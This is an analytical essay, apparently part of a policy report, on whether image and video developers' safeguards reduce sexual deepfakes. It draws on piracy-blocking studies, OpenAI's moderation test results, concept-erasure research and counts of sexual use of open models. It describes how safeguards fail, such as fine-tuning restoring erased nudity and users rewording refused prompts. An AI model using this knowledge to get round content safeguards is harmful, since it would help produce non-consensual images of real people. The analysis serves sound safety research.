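The 2022 essay and the 2025 paper differ more in emphasis than in substance. The essay says in one line that publishing training details wipes out every other limit on access, which sounds close to the argument Casper later rejected. But it also supports adding obstacles even where people can get around them, and it says that open generators of offensive images were probably inevitable but need not have come so soon.

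### What online piracy shows about blocked users

Kamachee and colleagues cite evidence from film, music and book piracy to support the claim that friction works. They report that removing links to pirated copies from search results raises legal sales by 11% to 14%, although anyone willing to look can still find a free copy.

They cite a Hudson Institute policy memo by the economist Michael Smith. The memo contains a figure of "more than 14 percent" for e-books. It doesn't contain the 11% figure for search links, which may come instead from a study of blocking whole websites.

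The e-book figure comes from *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?* (Reimers, 2016), which measured how sales of books changed after a private company began protecting them and compared this with sales of other books. Most of the gain came from stopping casual copying rather than professional piracy, which fits the argument about teenagers well. A year-long experiment described in *Internet Piracy And Book Sales A Field Experiment* was less encouraging. Researchers removed unauthorised copies of some books and left copies of others in place. Sales rose slightly, but the rise could not be distinguished from zero in a standard analysis. The result looked different once the researchers combined it with earlier studies.

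There is better evidence that small obstacles change behaviour. In *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?*, Sivan, Smith and Telang had people pick a film they wanted to see, gave them a $20 card and asked them to look for the film with a search engine the researchers had built. Some people saw ordinary results, while others saw results with either the legal or the pirate links moved to the top. With ordinary results, 80% got the film legally, compared with 94% when legal links came first and 56% when pirate links did. The effect held even for people whose first search terms showed that they meant to pirate. The study had 235 people complete the task, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the effect.

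But most people go through a search engine, while an image developer usually controls only one tool among many. The closest study to that situation is *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2018). British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in May 2012, 19 large piracy sites in late 2013 and another 52 in 2014. The researchers tracked what people did before and after each order.

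When internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, which reportedly had 3.7 million British users, total piracy fell only slightly and legal viewing didn't rise. People went to other piracy sites, to copies of the blocked one, or to services that hid which country they were in. When providers blocked 19 sites at once, piracy fell considerably and former users of those sites used paid streaming services 11% more. A third round of blocking had a similar effect. People who pirated moderately changed their habits most, while heavy pirates were less affected.

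Blocking one popular source of pirated material failed, which is awkward for anyone who cites piracy in defence of restraint by a single developer. The study is more encouraging about restraint by several developers together. It also suggests that they needn't all take part, since the second round of blocking worked even though there were 52 more sites left to block a year later. The university programme behind the study receives gifts from the American film industry's trade body, which has an interest in the answer, although Danaher and colleagues state that they worked without its oversight. They also reported that the first block failed, which is at least a sign of independence because the result was unwelcome to the industry.

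Even the results of successful piracy blocks apply only partly to deepfakes. Film pirates can switch to legal services, and the studies mostly measure whether they did. A boy who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful substitute. That could make him easier to stop, because his only alternative to breaking the rules is giving up, or more persistent, because nothing else will satisfy him. We can't tell which from piracy research. An 11% rise in legal viewing also doesn't mean 11% less piracy, so the figure is not a forecast of how many deepfakes a block would prevent.

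Piracy is also a repeated habit, since each new film means another visit to a site that may have disappeared. Nudification websites are similar, so blocking one interrupts its users every time they return. But a person needs to download an open-weight model only once, so making downloads harder protects people only from those who don't yet have the file.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

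A developer that publishes an open model can answer its critics by arguing that the marginal risk is low, because people can already make the same pictures with last year's model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a method for assessing open models. The analyst chooses a baseline, such as closed models or older technology, and works through six steps:

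1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defences or improve the old ones.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

The authors applied these steps to seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They are often cited as sceptics about the dangers of open models. They did find a low marginal risk for automated hacking, but they found a substantial one for fake intimate images.

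Kapoor and colleagues noted that people could already make sexual deepfakes before open image generators were available. A bot on the messaging service Telegram, for example, had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women using earlier techniques. Open models still added to the risk, because people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person and share the result with others, who needed no expertise to use it. Kapoor and colleagues also pointed to real incidents with clear victims. They thought it generally infeasible to stop image generators from spreading, since many ran on an iPhone or a MacBook. They had more hope for action against models made specifically for this abuse and against the sharing of the images.

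Their finding compares open models as a group with what came before them. For a developer deciding today whether to release one more model, the baseline includes every model others have already published. Against that baseline, the marginal risk may be small, and it will be small for the next developer too. Each release in a long series can look harmless by this test while together the releases make a harmful tool better, cheaper and easier to find. The method also allows other baselines, including a hosted release of the same model, so the result can depend on which one the analyst chooses.

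Shevlane and Dafoe accepted in 2020 that a publication does less harm if attackers would have made the discovery themselves. But they did not think researchers should excuse publication because another group will soon publish the same thing. They wanted researchers to ask instead what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field".

The rule makes sense as a way to set norms, since every developer could otherwise excuse itself by pointing to the others. It is less useful for predicting what one company's decision will do. If Stability AI was going to release its image generator in August 2022 whatever OpenAI did, OpenAI could have followed the rule and still prevented few images after that month. The rule has practical effects only if other developers adopt it or regulators impose it on them.

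The marginal risk framework also has no way to weigh harm against the benefits of openness, such as outside research and competition. Kapoor and his co-authors say it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. This omission matters less when a developer is considering removing only a model's ability to make sexual images, because most of those benefits would remain.

### Whether publication helps the defenders

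Some researchers argue that publication makes people safer. In computer security this is often true. Someone finds a flaw in a program and tells the maker, who sends every user a fix within weeks. After that, the published flaw is of little use to attackers. AI researchers borrowed this argument in 2019 to defend releasing text generators, saying that defenders needed access to study the threat.

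Shevlane and Dafoe asked when such reasoning holds. Publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge but couldn't have produced it themselves, a range of ability the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone". It helps defenders if a good defence exists and they can get it to everyone who needs it. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building, so publication helped burglars more than publishing a software flaw would have helped hackers. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble the locks more often than the software, because its misuse exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They tentatively concluded that publishing would harm security more than it helped in a significant fraction of cases.

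They didn't discuss sexual deepfakes, but their questions have a fairly clear answer in that case. Open weights are most useful to people who could never afford to train a generator, including almost everyone who makes these pictures. Defenders gain less. Researchers can use an open model to build detectors, which can help a website remove fakes or a victim prove that a picture is false, but a fake nude can humiliate someone even when everybody in her school knows it is fake. The main defensive benefit of open weights is probably that outside researchers can develop and test ways to remove a model's ability to make sexual images, but a developer could give selected researchers access to the weights without publishing them.

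### The dispute in numbers

The disagreement is easier to see with a simple formula. It is an illustration, and the values below are invented:

$$\text{images prevented} = N \times b \times (1 - s)$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts to make a sexual deepfake with one developer's tool, $b$ is the share that the developer blocks, and $s$ is the share of blocked users who succeed elsewhere. For simplicity, each attempt counts as one user and one picture.

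Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to create sexual deepfakes and the developer blocks 95% of them. If one blocked user in five finds another tool ($s$ = 0.2), the block prevents 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 760 images. If nine in ten do ($s$ = 0.9), it prevents 95. The developer would record 950 refusals in both cases.

With $s$ at 0.9, a perfect filter would prevent only 100 images, five more than before. Reducing $s$ to 0.8 with the original filter would double the number prevented, from 95 to 190. Developers can work on $b$ by themselves, and they report on it in their system cards. They have much less control over $s$, which depends on what other companies publish, what search engines and app stores list, and how much effort a blocked user will make. In the British piracy case, blocking one site left $s$ high and blocking 19 brought it down, so one developer's restraint prevents more when other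 developers are restrained too.

Both sides can accept this arithmetic. The pessimists think that $s$ is close to 1 once a free and capable tool exists. Kamachee and others who are optimistic about friction think that it stays well below 1 for casual users, who may be the majority. Averaging all users in the formula obscures this difference. The formula also treats $N$ as fixed, although a tool known for refusing may attract fewer attempts.

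Timing matters because $s$ can change suddenly. In a hypothetical case with 1,000 attempts a month, $s$ is 0.2 until an open copy appears and 0.9 afterwards. If the copy takes four months to appear, the block prevents 3,040 images before then and 760 in the remaining eight months of the year, for a total of 3,800. If the copy appears after one month, the year's total is 1,805. If it takes more than a year, as the open successor to Imagen Video did, the year's total is 9,120. Someone who believes that $s$ will end up near 1 can still favour withholding if the delay is long enough.

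Delay may also prevent some pictures from ever being made. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate in April may have lost interest by August, though a stalker with a lasting grudge may wait. Casper and colleagues valued delay because it gives lawmakers and safety researchers time to catch up. Four months is very little time to pass a law, but it may be enough for a website to ban the pictures and start removing them.

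## Controlled tests of the safeguards

In the formula for images prevented, $b$ is the share of attempts that a developer blocks. Testers can measure something close to it by sending the generator prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures and counting how many such pictures it returns. With a hosted model, the developer can test the whole system, including the checks around the generator. With an open-weight model, anyone can run the tests, and researchers can also retrain the model to see whether a safeguard still works.

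### One request, three checks

Suppose a boy uploads a photograph of a classmate to ChatGPT Images 2.5 and asks for a fake nude. The request must pass the three checks in OpenAI's moderation layer. The first can refuse it before the generator runs. The second, the input check, uses a monitoring model to assess the text and photograph together, which is important for nudification because the photograph alone is ordinary. OpenAI trained this model to reason about the user's intent as well as the rules. The third, the output check, examines the finished picture and can catch a request whose wording seemed innocent.

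OpenAI tested this system in September 2026 with prompts it had written to produce forbidden images. It ran them on both versions of the new generator, Sunburst and Flare, and on the older Images 2.0. These are the results for sexual content:

| Generator | Safe image | Blocked | Violating image that would have been shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
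| Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

Sunburst failed a quarter as often as Images 2.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. No other difference in the share of violating images shown was significant either, in any category OpenAI tested.

These percentages probably represent very few failures. OpenAI doesn't state how many sexual prompts it used, but the smallest set that fits every figure in the table is 193, with one failure for Sunburst, two for Flare and four for Images 2.0. OpenAI compared the generators with McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which two systems gave different results. With one failure against four, the p-value can't be lower than 0.25, well above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. One failure in 193 is also compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 3%. The results are therefore decent evidence that the moderation layer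 stops the great majority of such prompts, but they don't establish that Images 2.5 is safer than its predecessor.

The test results also bear only indirectly on sexual deepfakes. Sunburst's failure rate was 1.64% in the leftover category that includes compromising depictions of real people, about three times its rate for sexual content. That category mixes so many kinds of content that the rate for deepfakes alone could be higher or lower.

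The September results describe a generator that OpenAI has since replaced. Its successor, Images 2.6, launched in November and has a separate system card on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

Outside testing suggests that hosted systems are hard but not impossible to defeat. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) had a human-verified success rate of at most 13% against the leading ones. Their tests mainly concerned nudity rather than real people and are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

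### Where the protection sits

In OpenAI's test, Sunburst answered 77.0% of hostile prompts across all categories with a safe picture. The share was 83.1% for violent content but only 10.4% for sexual content, where the moderation layer blocked nearly all the remaining prompts. This suggests that the protection against sexual images comes mostly from the checks around the generator rather than the generator itself.

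This evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI doesn't report how many prompts each of the three checks blocked. If the first check refused most of them, nobody learned what the generator would have drawn for those prompts.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) is more informative on this point, although it combines all categories. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from hostile prompts, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them (22.0%) broke the rules. OpenAI calculated that its image check would have caught 598 of those 685 (87.3%) and its prompt check 529 (77.2%). Together, the two checks would have caught 658 (96.1%) and missed 27.

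The moderation layer reduced the share of violating images from 22.0% to 0.9%. Someone who stole the weights and ran the generator without the checks could expect a rate closer to 22.0% from prompts like these. The two checks overlapped a lot. The prompt check added only 60 catches to those of the image check, so the image check alone would have provided most of the protection.

OpenAI also tested a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about a request before generating an image and often turns a forbidden request into an acceptable one. Only 6.7% of its images broke the rules before blocking. But the checks caught just 87.5% of those, so 0.8% of all images would have reached the user, almost the same as in the ordinary mode. Perhaps the violations that remained after the reasoning were the subtle ones, which are also harder for the checks to catch.

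A company can make a moderation layer look good by having it refuse too much, and neither system card reports how often the checks refuse harmless requests. *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a request for six pictures from the Images 2.0 model that returned none. The error message said the output check had detected sexual content. The developer objected that OpenAI moderated outside developers more strictly than ChatGPT users. One complaint doesn't show how common such refusals are.

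### Why the failure rate can't be multiplied by traffic

*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* says people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools when the company published the September results. The 0.52% rate can't be used to estimate how many of those are forbidden sexual images, because it applies to sexual prompts that OpenAI designed to break its rules, and most people ask for things like birthday cards and product shots. OpenAI warns that the numbers are "not representative" of ordinary traffic.

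Estimating the true number of pictures that get through requires knowing how many hostile sexual requests people make, which OpenAI hasn't published. Two invented proportions show how much the estimate depends on that figure. If one request in 100,000 were hostile and sexual, there would be 30,000 a week, and a failure rate of 0.52% would let through about 156 pictures. At one in 1,000, the same rate would let through about 15,600.

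Even with the right number of requests, the failure rate in tests might not match the rate in real use. A prompt in which a teenager types exactly what he wants is probably easier to catch than one written by a specialist. A persistent user may be harder to catch than a fixed set of test prompts, since he can keep rewording a refused request until OpenAI suspends his account.

The failure rate also depends on how the developer tests. In April, OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 in its ordinary mode implied that 0.9% of hostile prompts led to a violating image that the checks missed. In September, OpenAI reported an overall failure rate of 1.64% for the same generator. Neither number is a fixed property of the product, since the prompts, the grading or the safeguards may have changed in between.

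### Leaving sexual pictures out of the training data

None of these checks protects a model whose weights are public, so a developer who wants to publish the weights has to build the protection into them. The most obvious way is to filter the training data, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.0. *HOSE* (2026), which proposes a way to remove abilities from trained models, treats data cleaning and add-on filters as a necessary but superficial first line of defence, because users can often get around them, for instance by fine-tuning the model.

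*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested whether fine-tuning could teach an image model a subject missing from its training data. The study used harmless stand-ins, including Sprigatito, a cartoon cat from the Pokémon games. The researchers could not get the model to draw Sprigatito through prompts, so it behaved like a model whose developer had filtered out every picture of the character. After they fine-tuned it on pictures of Sprigatito from a web search, it could draw the character. It could also draw Sprigatito wearing glasses, combining the new subject with a concept it had already learned.

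The researchers concluded that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. The conclusion about open-weight models is right for anyone willing to fine-tune a model or download one that somebody else has fine-tuned. But it seems too strong for a person who only types prompts, since prompts alone never produced the cat. By the effort test, a good filter does achieve something. The result also may not extend to sexual images. A cartoon character has one distinctive look, while convincing sexual images involve many bodies and poses, so a model that never saw any might need much more training to generate them well.

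### Removing an ability after training

The alternative is to train the model normally and then remove the unwanted ability, which researchers call concept erasure. It is far cheaper than filtering the data and training again from the start. Many methods exist, and one common approach uses the network's own predictions against it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, retrain the network to predict

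$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_0(z, \varnothing) - \lambda\left[\epsilon_0(z, c) - \epsilon_0(z, \varnothing)\right]$$

whenever it receives the unwanted caption $c$. Here $\epsilon_0(z, c)$ is the original network's guess at the noise in the compressed picture $z$ when it has that caption, and $\epsilon_0(z, \varnothing)$ is its guess with no caption at all. The difference between the two, in brackets, is the direction in which the caption pulls the picture. Subtracting it, with a strength set by $\lambda$, teaches the network to move away from the concept when somebody asks for it.

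Researchers often test methods for removing nudity from image generators by generating images from a standard set of 4,703 prompts and counting the exposed body parts that a program called NudeNet detects. These methods are improving on this measure. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) describes a way of training on more varied prompts. Adding it to two existing methods reduced detections by 44% and 52%.

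A detection in these counts can be much milder than anything in a sexual deepfake. Li and colleagues, who used the same prompts, show detections in nine categories, including armpits and bellies. A diffusion model also starts from random noise, so the same prompt can produce a safe picture once and a nude the next time. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) therefore retested the prompts that had looked safe from one random start, running each from 20 others to see how often nudity returned. If a prompt produces nudity in 5% of runs, for example, a single run will usually miss it, but 20 independent runs will reveal it about 64% of the time. Someone with their own copy of the model can run a prompt as often as they like.

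### What ordinary fine-tuning does to the removal

People who download an open-weight model often fine-tune it, usually for harmless purposes such as teaching it to draw their dog or imitate a drawing style. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reported that fine-tuning can bring back content the developer had suppressed, even when the new training pictures are harmless. The problem also affects companies that keep their weights private but let customers fine-tune the model on company servers. A customer's model may become less safe even if the company inspects the training pictures and finds nothing wrong with them.

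*SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for this problem, calls the result a "silent" safety failure. A person who fine-tunes a model on cartoons checks whether it draws better cartoons, but has no particular reason to test whether it has also started producing nudes.

Two results in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) suggest how large the effect is, though both come from few images. Annotators labelled 43 pictures from an edited version of FLUX, a newer open-weight generator, as safe. After fine-tuning, 12 of the 43 moved to other categories. On an older version of Stable Diffusion, the separate filter for sexual content also missed more of the pictures it should have caught after fine-tuning. In one setting, the number it blacked out fell from seven to none.

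Li and colleagues compared removal methods more systematically. They used seven methods to remove a concept from Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned each resulting model with DreamBooth on four pictures of a dog, and measured how often the concept came back. Their main comparison uses the concept "gun" rather than nudity, so the table shows how durable removal is in general. The harder test uses prompts chosen to bring the concept out.

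| Removal method | Basic test, before | Basic test, after | Harder test, before | Harder test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 36% | 48% |
| FMN | 26% | 30% | 64% | 70% |
| SPM | 22% | 24% | 60% | 68% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 10% | 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| SHACE (new method) | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

Fine-tuning on four dog pictures weakened every method on both tests. ESD and Co-Erasing, which had scored among the best beforehand, weakened the most, so a developer who tests a model only at release could easily choose the wrong method. The measurements are noisy, though. On a third test, which also searches for prompts that cause failures, ESD's failure rate fell from 47% to 24% after the same fine-tuning.

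The new method, SHACE, is based on how fine-tuning affects attention heads, small components of the network that help control how much each part of the input affects each part of the picture. Li and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning changes some heads very little. When they fine-tuned a model after removing a concept, these stable heads were also closer than the others to their original behaviour. They reasoned that a removal stored in the stable heads would wear off first. SHACE therefore identifies the 30 most stable heads, leaves them unchanged and removes the concept by changing the rest of the network.

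Without this protection, the same training procedure let guns return in 34% of basic tests after fine-tuning on the dog pictures, up from none. The protection reduced this to 6%, but when Li and colleagues protected 30 heads at random instead, the figure was 4%. Choosing the heads carefully helped only on the harder test, where guns appeared after fine-tuning 42% of the time with the random choice and 16% with SHACE. So some of the benefit may come simply from changing less of the network. SHACE continued to suppress the concept as the researchers lengthened the fine-tuning from 200 to 600 steps, each a small update to the model's weights.

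### When someone retrains the model on purpose

Fine-tuning a model on dog pictures is an easier test of a safeguard than fine-tuning it on sexual images, which is what a person who wants such images will do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor others like it can guarantee that a removed ability stays removed after this kind of fine-tuning. Much of the research doesn't address the problem. *TEA* (2026), for example, presents a removal method that its developers tested against people who craft clever prompts, including people with full access to the model's internals, but they left testing against people who change the weights to future work.

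Kamachee and colleagues reviewed this research and found most removal methods brittle. The most encouraging result they cite is a 2025 method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual material chosen to restore the removed ability. That is about four times as long as the longest DreamBooth run that Li and colleagues report, and a real advance over methods that can be weakened by fine-tuning on four pictures of a dog.

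The protection is still limited. A result for "up to 2,500 steps" doesn't show whether the safeguard holds at step 5,000, and people who already train adapters at home could probably run the extra steps. They may not need to if an older model without the safeguard gives them what they want. Kamachee and colleagues add that researchers rarely test open-weight models under harmful fine-tuning, so for most downloadable models, nobody has published even a rough number of steps.

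Such a number would be useful because it would measure effort, which a refusal rate doesn't. But, as with adapters, if the first person shares the result, others don't have to repeat the effort.

Both kinds of experiment mainly test whether an image generator's safeguards stop that generator from making sexual deepfakes. They don't measure how many people switch to other tools, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how many sexual deepfakes are made in total.

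## Comparisons of models released with and without sexual training data

Laboratory tests can show how filtering the training data changes a model, but comparisons of released models are needed to help show what people do with a model once they can download it. The best-known comparison is between two versions of Stable Diffusion released within months of each other, the first trained on web pictures that included pornography and the second on a filtered set. Kamachee and colleagues counted what people had made with each version and published on a large sharing site, then did something similar for ten video generators. Nobody randomly assigned users to models in these observational studies, so any other difference between the models could also explain the findings.

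### The filter in Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI released the first versions of Stable Diffusion between August and October 2022 and version 2.0 that November, all trained on pictures from LAION-5B. For version 2, the company filtered the pictures with a classifier that scores how likely each one is to be unsafe. A description of version 2.1 on Microsoft's Azure service gives the cut-off as 0.1, which it calls conservative. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of fast image generators, applied a looser cut-off of 0.2 to a subset of LAION-5B and kept over 90% of the pictures. It also notes that developers usually disclose little about their training data, so this much detail about a filter is unusual.

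Stability AI's filter was meant to stop the model from making sexual images of children, not sexual deepfakes of adults. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that it had to block either pictures of children or pornography, because a model that could make both was "a recipe for disaster" (Fortune, 2022). He also told critics that they could fine-tune the model on sexual content themselves, according to The Decoder.

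### What the Civitai counts show

Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for pictures made with each version, using the terms "nsfw", "nude" and "naked", and added up the hits. They also counted the variants (fine-tuned models and adapters) that users had published for each version, and how many of these had a sexual tag. In a 2026 revision they added SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model from July 2023. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it.

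| | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual pictures in training data | Yes | Mostly filtered out | Not disclosed |
| Sexual image hits | At least 179,345 | 128 | At least 300,000 |
| Sexual variants | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual variants per ordinary variant | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary variants | About 76,000 | About 930 | About 28,000 |

The image hit counts are approximate. Civitai shows at most 100,000 results per search, and the "nsfw" search for version 1 exceeded that limit, so the true number is higher. But a picture that matches all three search terms may be counted three times. The SDXL figure equals the total of three searches at the limit, so it can't be used to determine whether SDXL or version 1 has more sexual pictures.

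Version 1 has 1,400 times as many sexual image hits as version 2 and about 200 times as many sexual variants. It would be a mistake to credit the filter with all of that, because people used version 2 less for everything. Version 1 also has about 81 times as many ordinary variants, for things like drawing styles and landscapes. The gap in sexual variants can be split into two parts:

$$\frac{37{,}075}{186} \approx 199 \approx 81 \times 2.45$$

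The factor of 81 reflects version 2's general unpopularity. Only the factor of 2.45 is specific to sexual content. It is the ratio of the share of version 1's variants that are sexual (0.49) to the same share for version 2 (0.20). If version 2 had matched version 1's share, it would have had about 456 sexual variants instead of 186. That difference of about 270 is tiny compared with version 1's 37,075 sexual variants.

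A factor of 2.45 is still a real difference, and a fairer figure than 199, but it doesn't measure the filter's effect either. It could understate the effect, because some people make both sexual and ordinary variants. If the filter drove them away, their ordinary work went too, and the filter caused part of the factor of 81. The figure could also overstate the effect, because people who wanted sexual pictures had the most reason to leave. The low ratio may partly reflect who stayed, even if nobody stopped making such pictures.

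### What else changed in version 2

The filter was one of several changes. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* describes the new text encoder, which turns a written prompt into numbers for the image model, as the most relevant of them. Version 1 used OpenAI's CLIP, and version 2 replaced it with OpenCLIP. After the switch, users found it harder to get pictures of celebrities or imitations of particular artists. Fortune reports that Mostaque attributed those losses to the encoding and only the loss of sexual content to the cleaned data.

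So version 2 got worse at both abilities that a sexual deepfake requires, for different reasons. If people made few sexual deepfakes with version 2, that would therefore not show that filtering alone was the cause. A developer who copied the filter but kept the old encoder might see a smaller drop.

The filter also seems to have made version 2.0 worse at drawing people. When Stability AI released version 2.1 that December, it said it had made the filter less aggressive after feedback from users, because the old setting had removed too many harmless pictures. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) promised better anatomy and hands. So some users with no interest in nudity probably avoided version 2.0 because of the filter.

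### Where the users went

Anyone who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1, which was still available, along with the guides and add-ons people had already made for it. One Reddit user quoted by Kamachee and colleagues wrote that people had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't generate sexual content. Most of these users probably kept making sexual pictures, since they already had a free tool for it on their computers.

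This substitution is probably the main reason the gap between the two versions is so large. The counts can't prove this because they are totals. Monthly figures would show whether people made fewer sexual pictures with version 1 after version 2 came out. Kamachee and colleagues call the case a "notable empirical success story" of data filtering. It was a success by the own-tool test, and by the effort test for anyone who had only version 2, but the data show no sign that the total fell.

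But this case was also an unusually hard test of filtering. The unfiltered model was only three months old, and people preferred it for many purposes. If the filtered model had been much better than anything else, people who wanted sexual pictures would have had to accept worse ones or do the fine-tuning themselves. Stability AI's later models are therefore important, because they improved on version 1 and gave those users a reason to switch.

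Version 2.1 still had a filter, but a looser one. With SDXL, the company "appears to have reverted" to training on sexual content following the backlash, according to Kamachee and colleagues. This is an inference, because SDXL's technical report contains no details about sexual content in the training data. The main evidence is that people went on to make a lot of sexual material with the model. The backlash did lead to version 2.1 and is a plausible motive for SDXL too, but the company's reasons for SDXL are not documented.

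If high sexual use is the reason for thinking that SDXL's training data was unfiltered, SDXL can't also count as separate evidence that unfiltered data leads to high sexual use. The researchers present the three generations together as suggesting a strong association between filtering and low sexual use, but without SDXL, the comparison is between one filtered model and one unfiltered model from the same company, which also use different encoders.

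### Ten open video models

To choose video models, Kamachee and colleagues searched Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models, for general-purpose generators from 2024 or later that had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025. They found ten model families, including Wan 2.x from the Chinese company Alibaba.

To count how people used these models, the researchers then explored more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, most of which had no usable counts. They chose six Reddit forums (three ordinary and three sexual), Civitai, and a site that archives material from Civitai. On Reddit they counted search results for each model's name. On Civitai and the archive they searched for models twice, with the sexual-content filter off and then on, and took the difference as the sexual count. They also counted videos on Civitai, using the same three search terms as before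 to find the sexual ones.

From these counts they worked out each model's share of the sexual results and its share of the ordinary results, and divided one by the other. If $x_m$ is the number of sexual hits for model $m$ and $o_m$ the number of ordinary hits, the ratio is

$$R_m = \frac{x_m / \sum_k x_k}{o_m / \sum_k o_k}$$

where the sums run over all the models counted in that place. A ratio above 1 means that a model has a bigger share of the sexual results than of the ordinary ones. Dividing in this way corrects for popularity, which was the problem with the raw Stable Diffusion counts.

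The researchers identify four models as disproportionately used for sexual content. Each cell gives the model's share of sexual results, its share of ordinary results, and the ratio of the two.

| Model | Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40.08%, 15.79% (2.54) | 61.96%, 41.20% (1.50) | 94.08%, 90.62% (1.04) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.51%, 23.95% (1.90) | 7.81%, 8.80% (0.89) | No data |
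| HunyuanVideo | 6.04%, 8.66% (0.70) | 15.85%, 23.67% (0.67) | 4.89%, 3.29% (1.48) |
| LTX-Video | 0.45%, 10.88% (0.04) | 5.85%, 2.51% (2.33) | 1.01%, 6.05% (0.17) |

Only Wan has a ratio above 1 everywhere it was measured. The other three models are each above 1 in one place and below 1 elsewhere, so the case against them is much weaker. LTX-Video's ratio ranges from 0.04 to 2.33, which suggests that the result depends heavily on where it is measured.

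Wan's ratio of 1.04 for Civitai videos could not have been much higher. Wan was used to make 90.62% of the ordinary videos, so its ratio would have been only 1.10 even if it had been used to make every sexual one. When one model is used for nearly everything on a site, the share of sexual videos made with it (94% for Wan) is more informative than the ratio.

The search terms add some noise. The researchers used several names for each model, such as "Wan" and "Wan2". Some names, such as "Cosmos" and "mochi", are also common words. On a forum for AI art, a search for "Cosmos" could easily return pictures of galaxies. That would raise the model's ordinary count and lower its ratio, so I wouldn't put much weight on its ratio of 0.01 on Reddit.

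A more serious problem is that the results cover sexual content in general. The researchers used it as a stand-in for sexual deepfakes, which they avoided searching for on legal and ethical grounds. Some of that content is cartoon pornography with no real person in it, though the researchers checked and found that none of the video models seemed to be used mainly for cartoons. Civitai had also banned models made to depict real people some months earlier. If the ban worked even moderately well, the site was missing much of the material most relevant to sexual deepfakes.

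They also searched Reddit for Grok Imagine, xAI's hosted video generator, which the company had deliberately allowed to make sexual videos, and found a ratio of 0.58. Weeks later, people were making sexual deepfakes on a large scale with Grok's image editor. The two tools are different, but a developer reassured by the low ratio would have been badly wrong.

### A filtered model at the top

Wan complicates the simple argument for filtering, because Alibaba says it filtered Wan's data too. In one sentence on the subject in its Wan 2.1 technical report, the company says it scored all its training data for sexual content and filtered out what was inappropriate. Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba for details and received no reply. They conclude that the filter was not a strong safeguard.

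The filter may have been weak. With a cut-off of 0.9, for example, a developer could truthfully report filtering all the training data and still leave in a great deal of pornography. The filter may also have worked, and users may have then restored the model's ability to generate sexual content. Civitai hosts thousands of adapters for video generators, some of them made for sexual content.

The second explanation would also help account for the difference between Wan and Stable Diffusion 2. People who found Stable Diffusion 2 useless for nudity had a good alternative, so they had little reason to fine-tune it. In 2025 people who wanted an open video generator had fewer good options, so Wan may have been worth fine-tuning. If so, the same filter could lead users to abandon one model and fine-tune another, depending on what else they could download. Nobody has tested this, and outsiders can't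 test it properly without knowing how Alibaba filtered its data.

### What the ten developers reported

Kamachee and colleagues checked the technical reports and licences for all ten video models for five kinds of safeguard, and wrote to every developer. Only the developers of CogVideoX replied, and their reply was brief.

| Safeguard | Developers reporting it | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering sexual training data | 2 of 10 | Wan 2.x in one sentence; CogVideoX by email, without saying how |
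| Removing abilities after training, or making them hard to restore | 0 of 10 | |
| Testing for sexual content | 2 of 10 | Cosmos in its report; CogVideoX by email, without saying how |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 | |
| Licence terms against NCII | 5 of 10 | From one sentence to two sections |

The developers of LTX-Video, SeedVR2 and Mochi 1 mentioned none of the five. None of the ten developers reported testing whether fine-tuning could make their models produce sexual content, although fine-tuned variants account for much of the misuse.

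A developer that doesn't mention a filter may still have used one. The researchers read only English documents, and several of the developers work in other languages. The researchers also point out that a company may not disclose a filter because describing it invites criticism.

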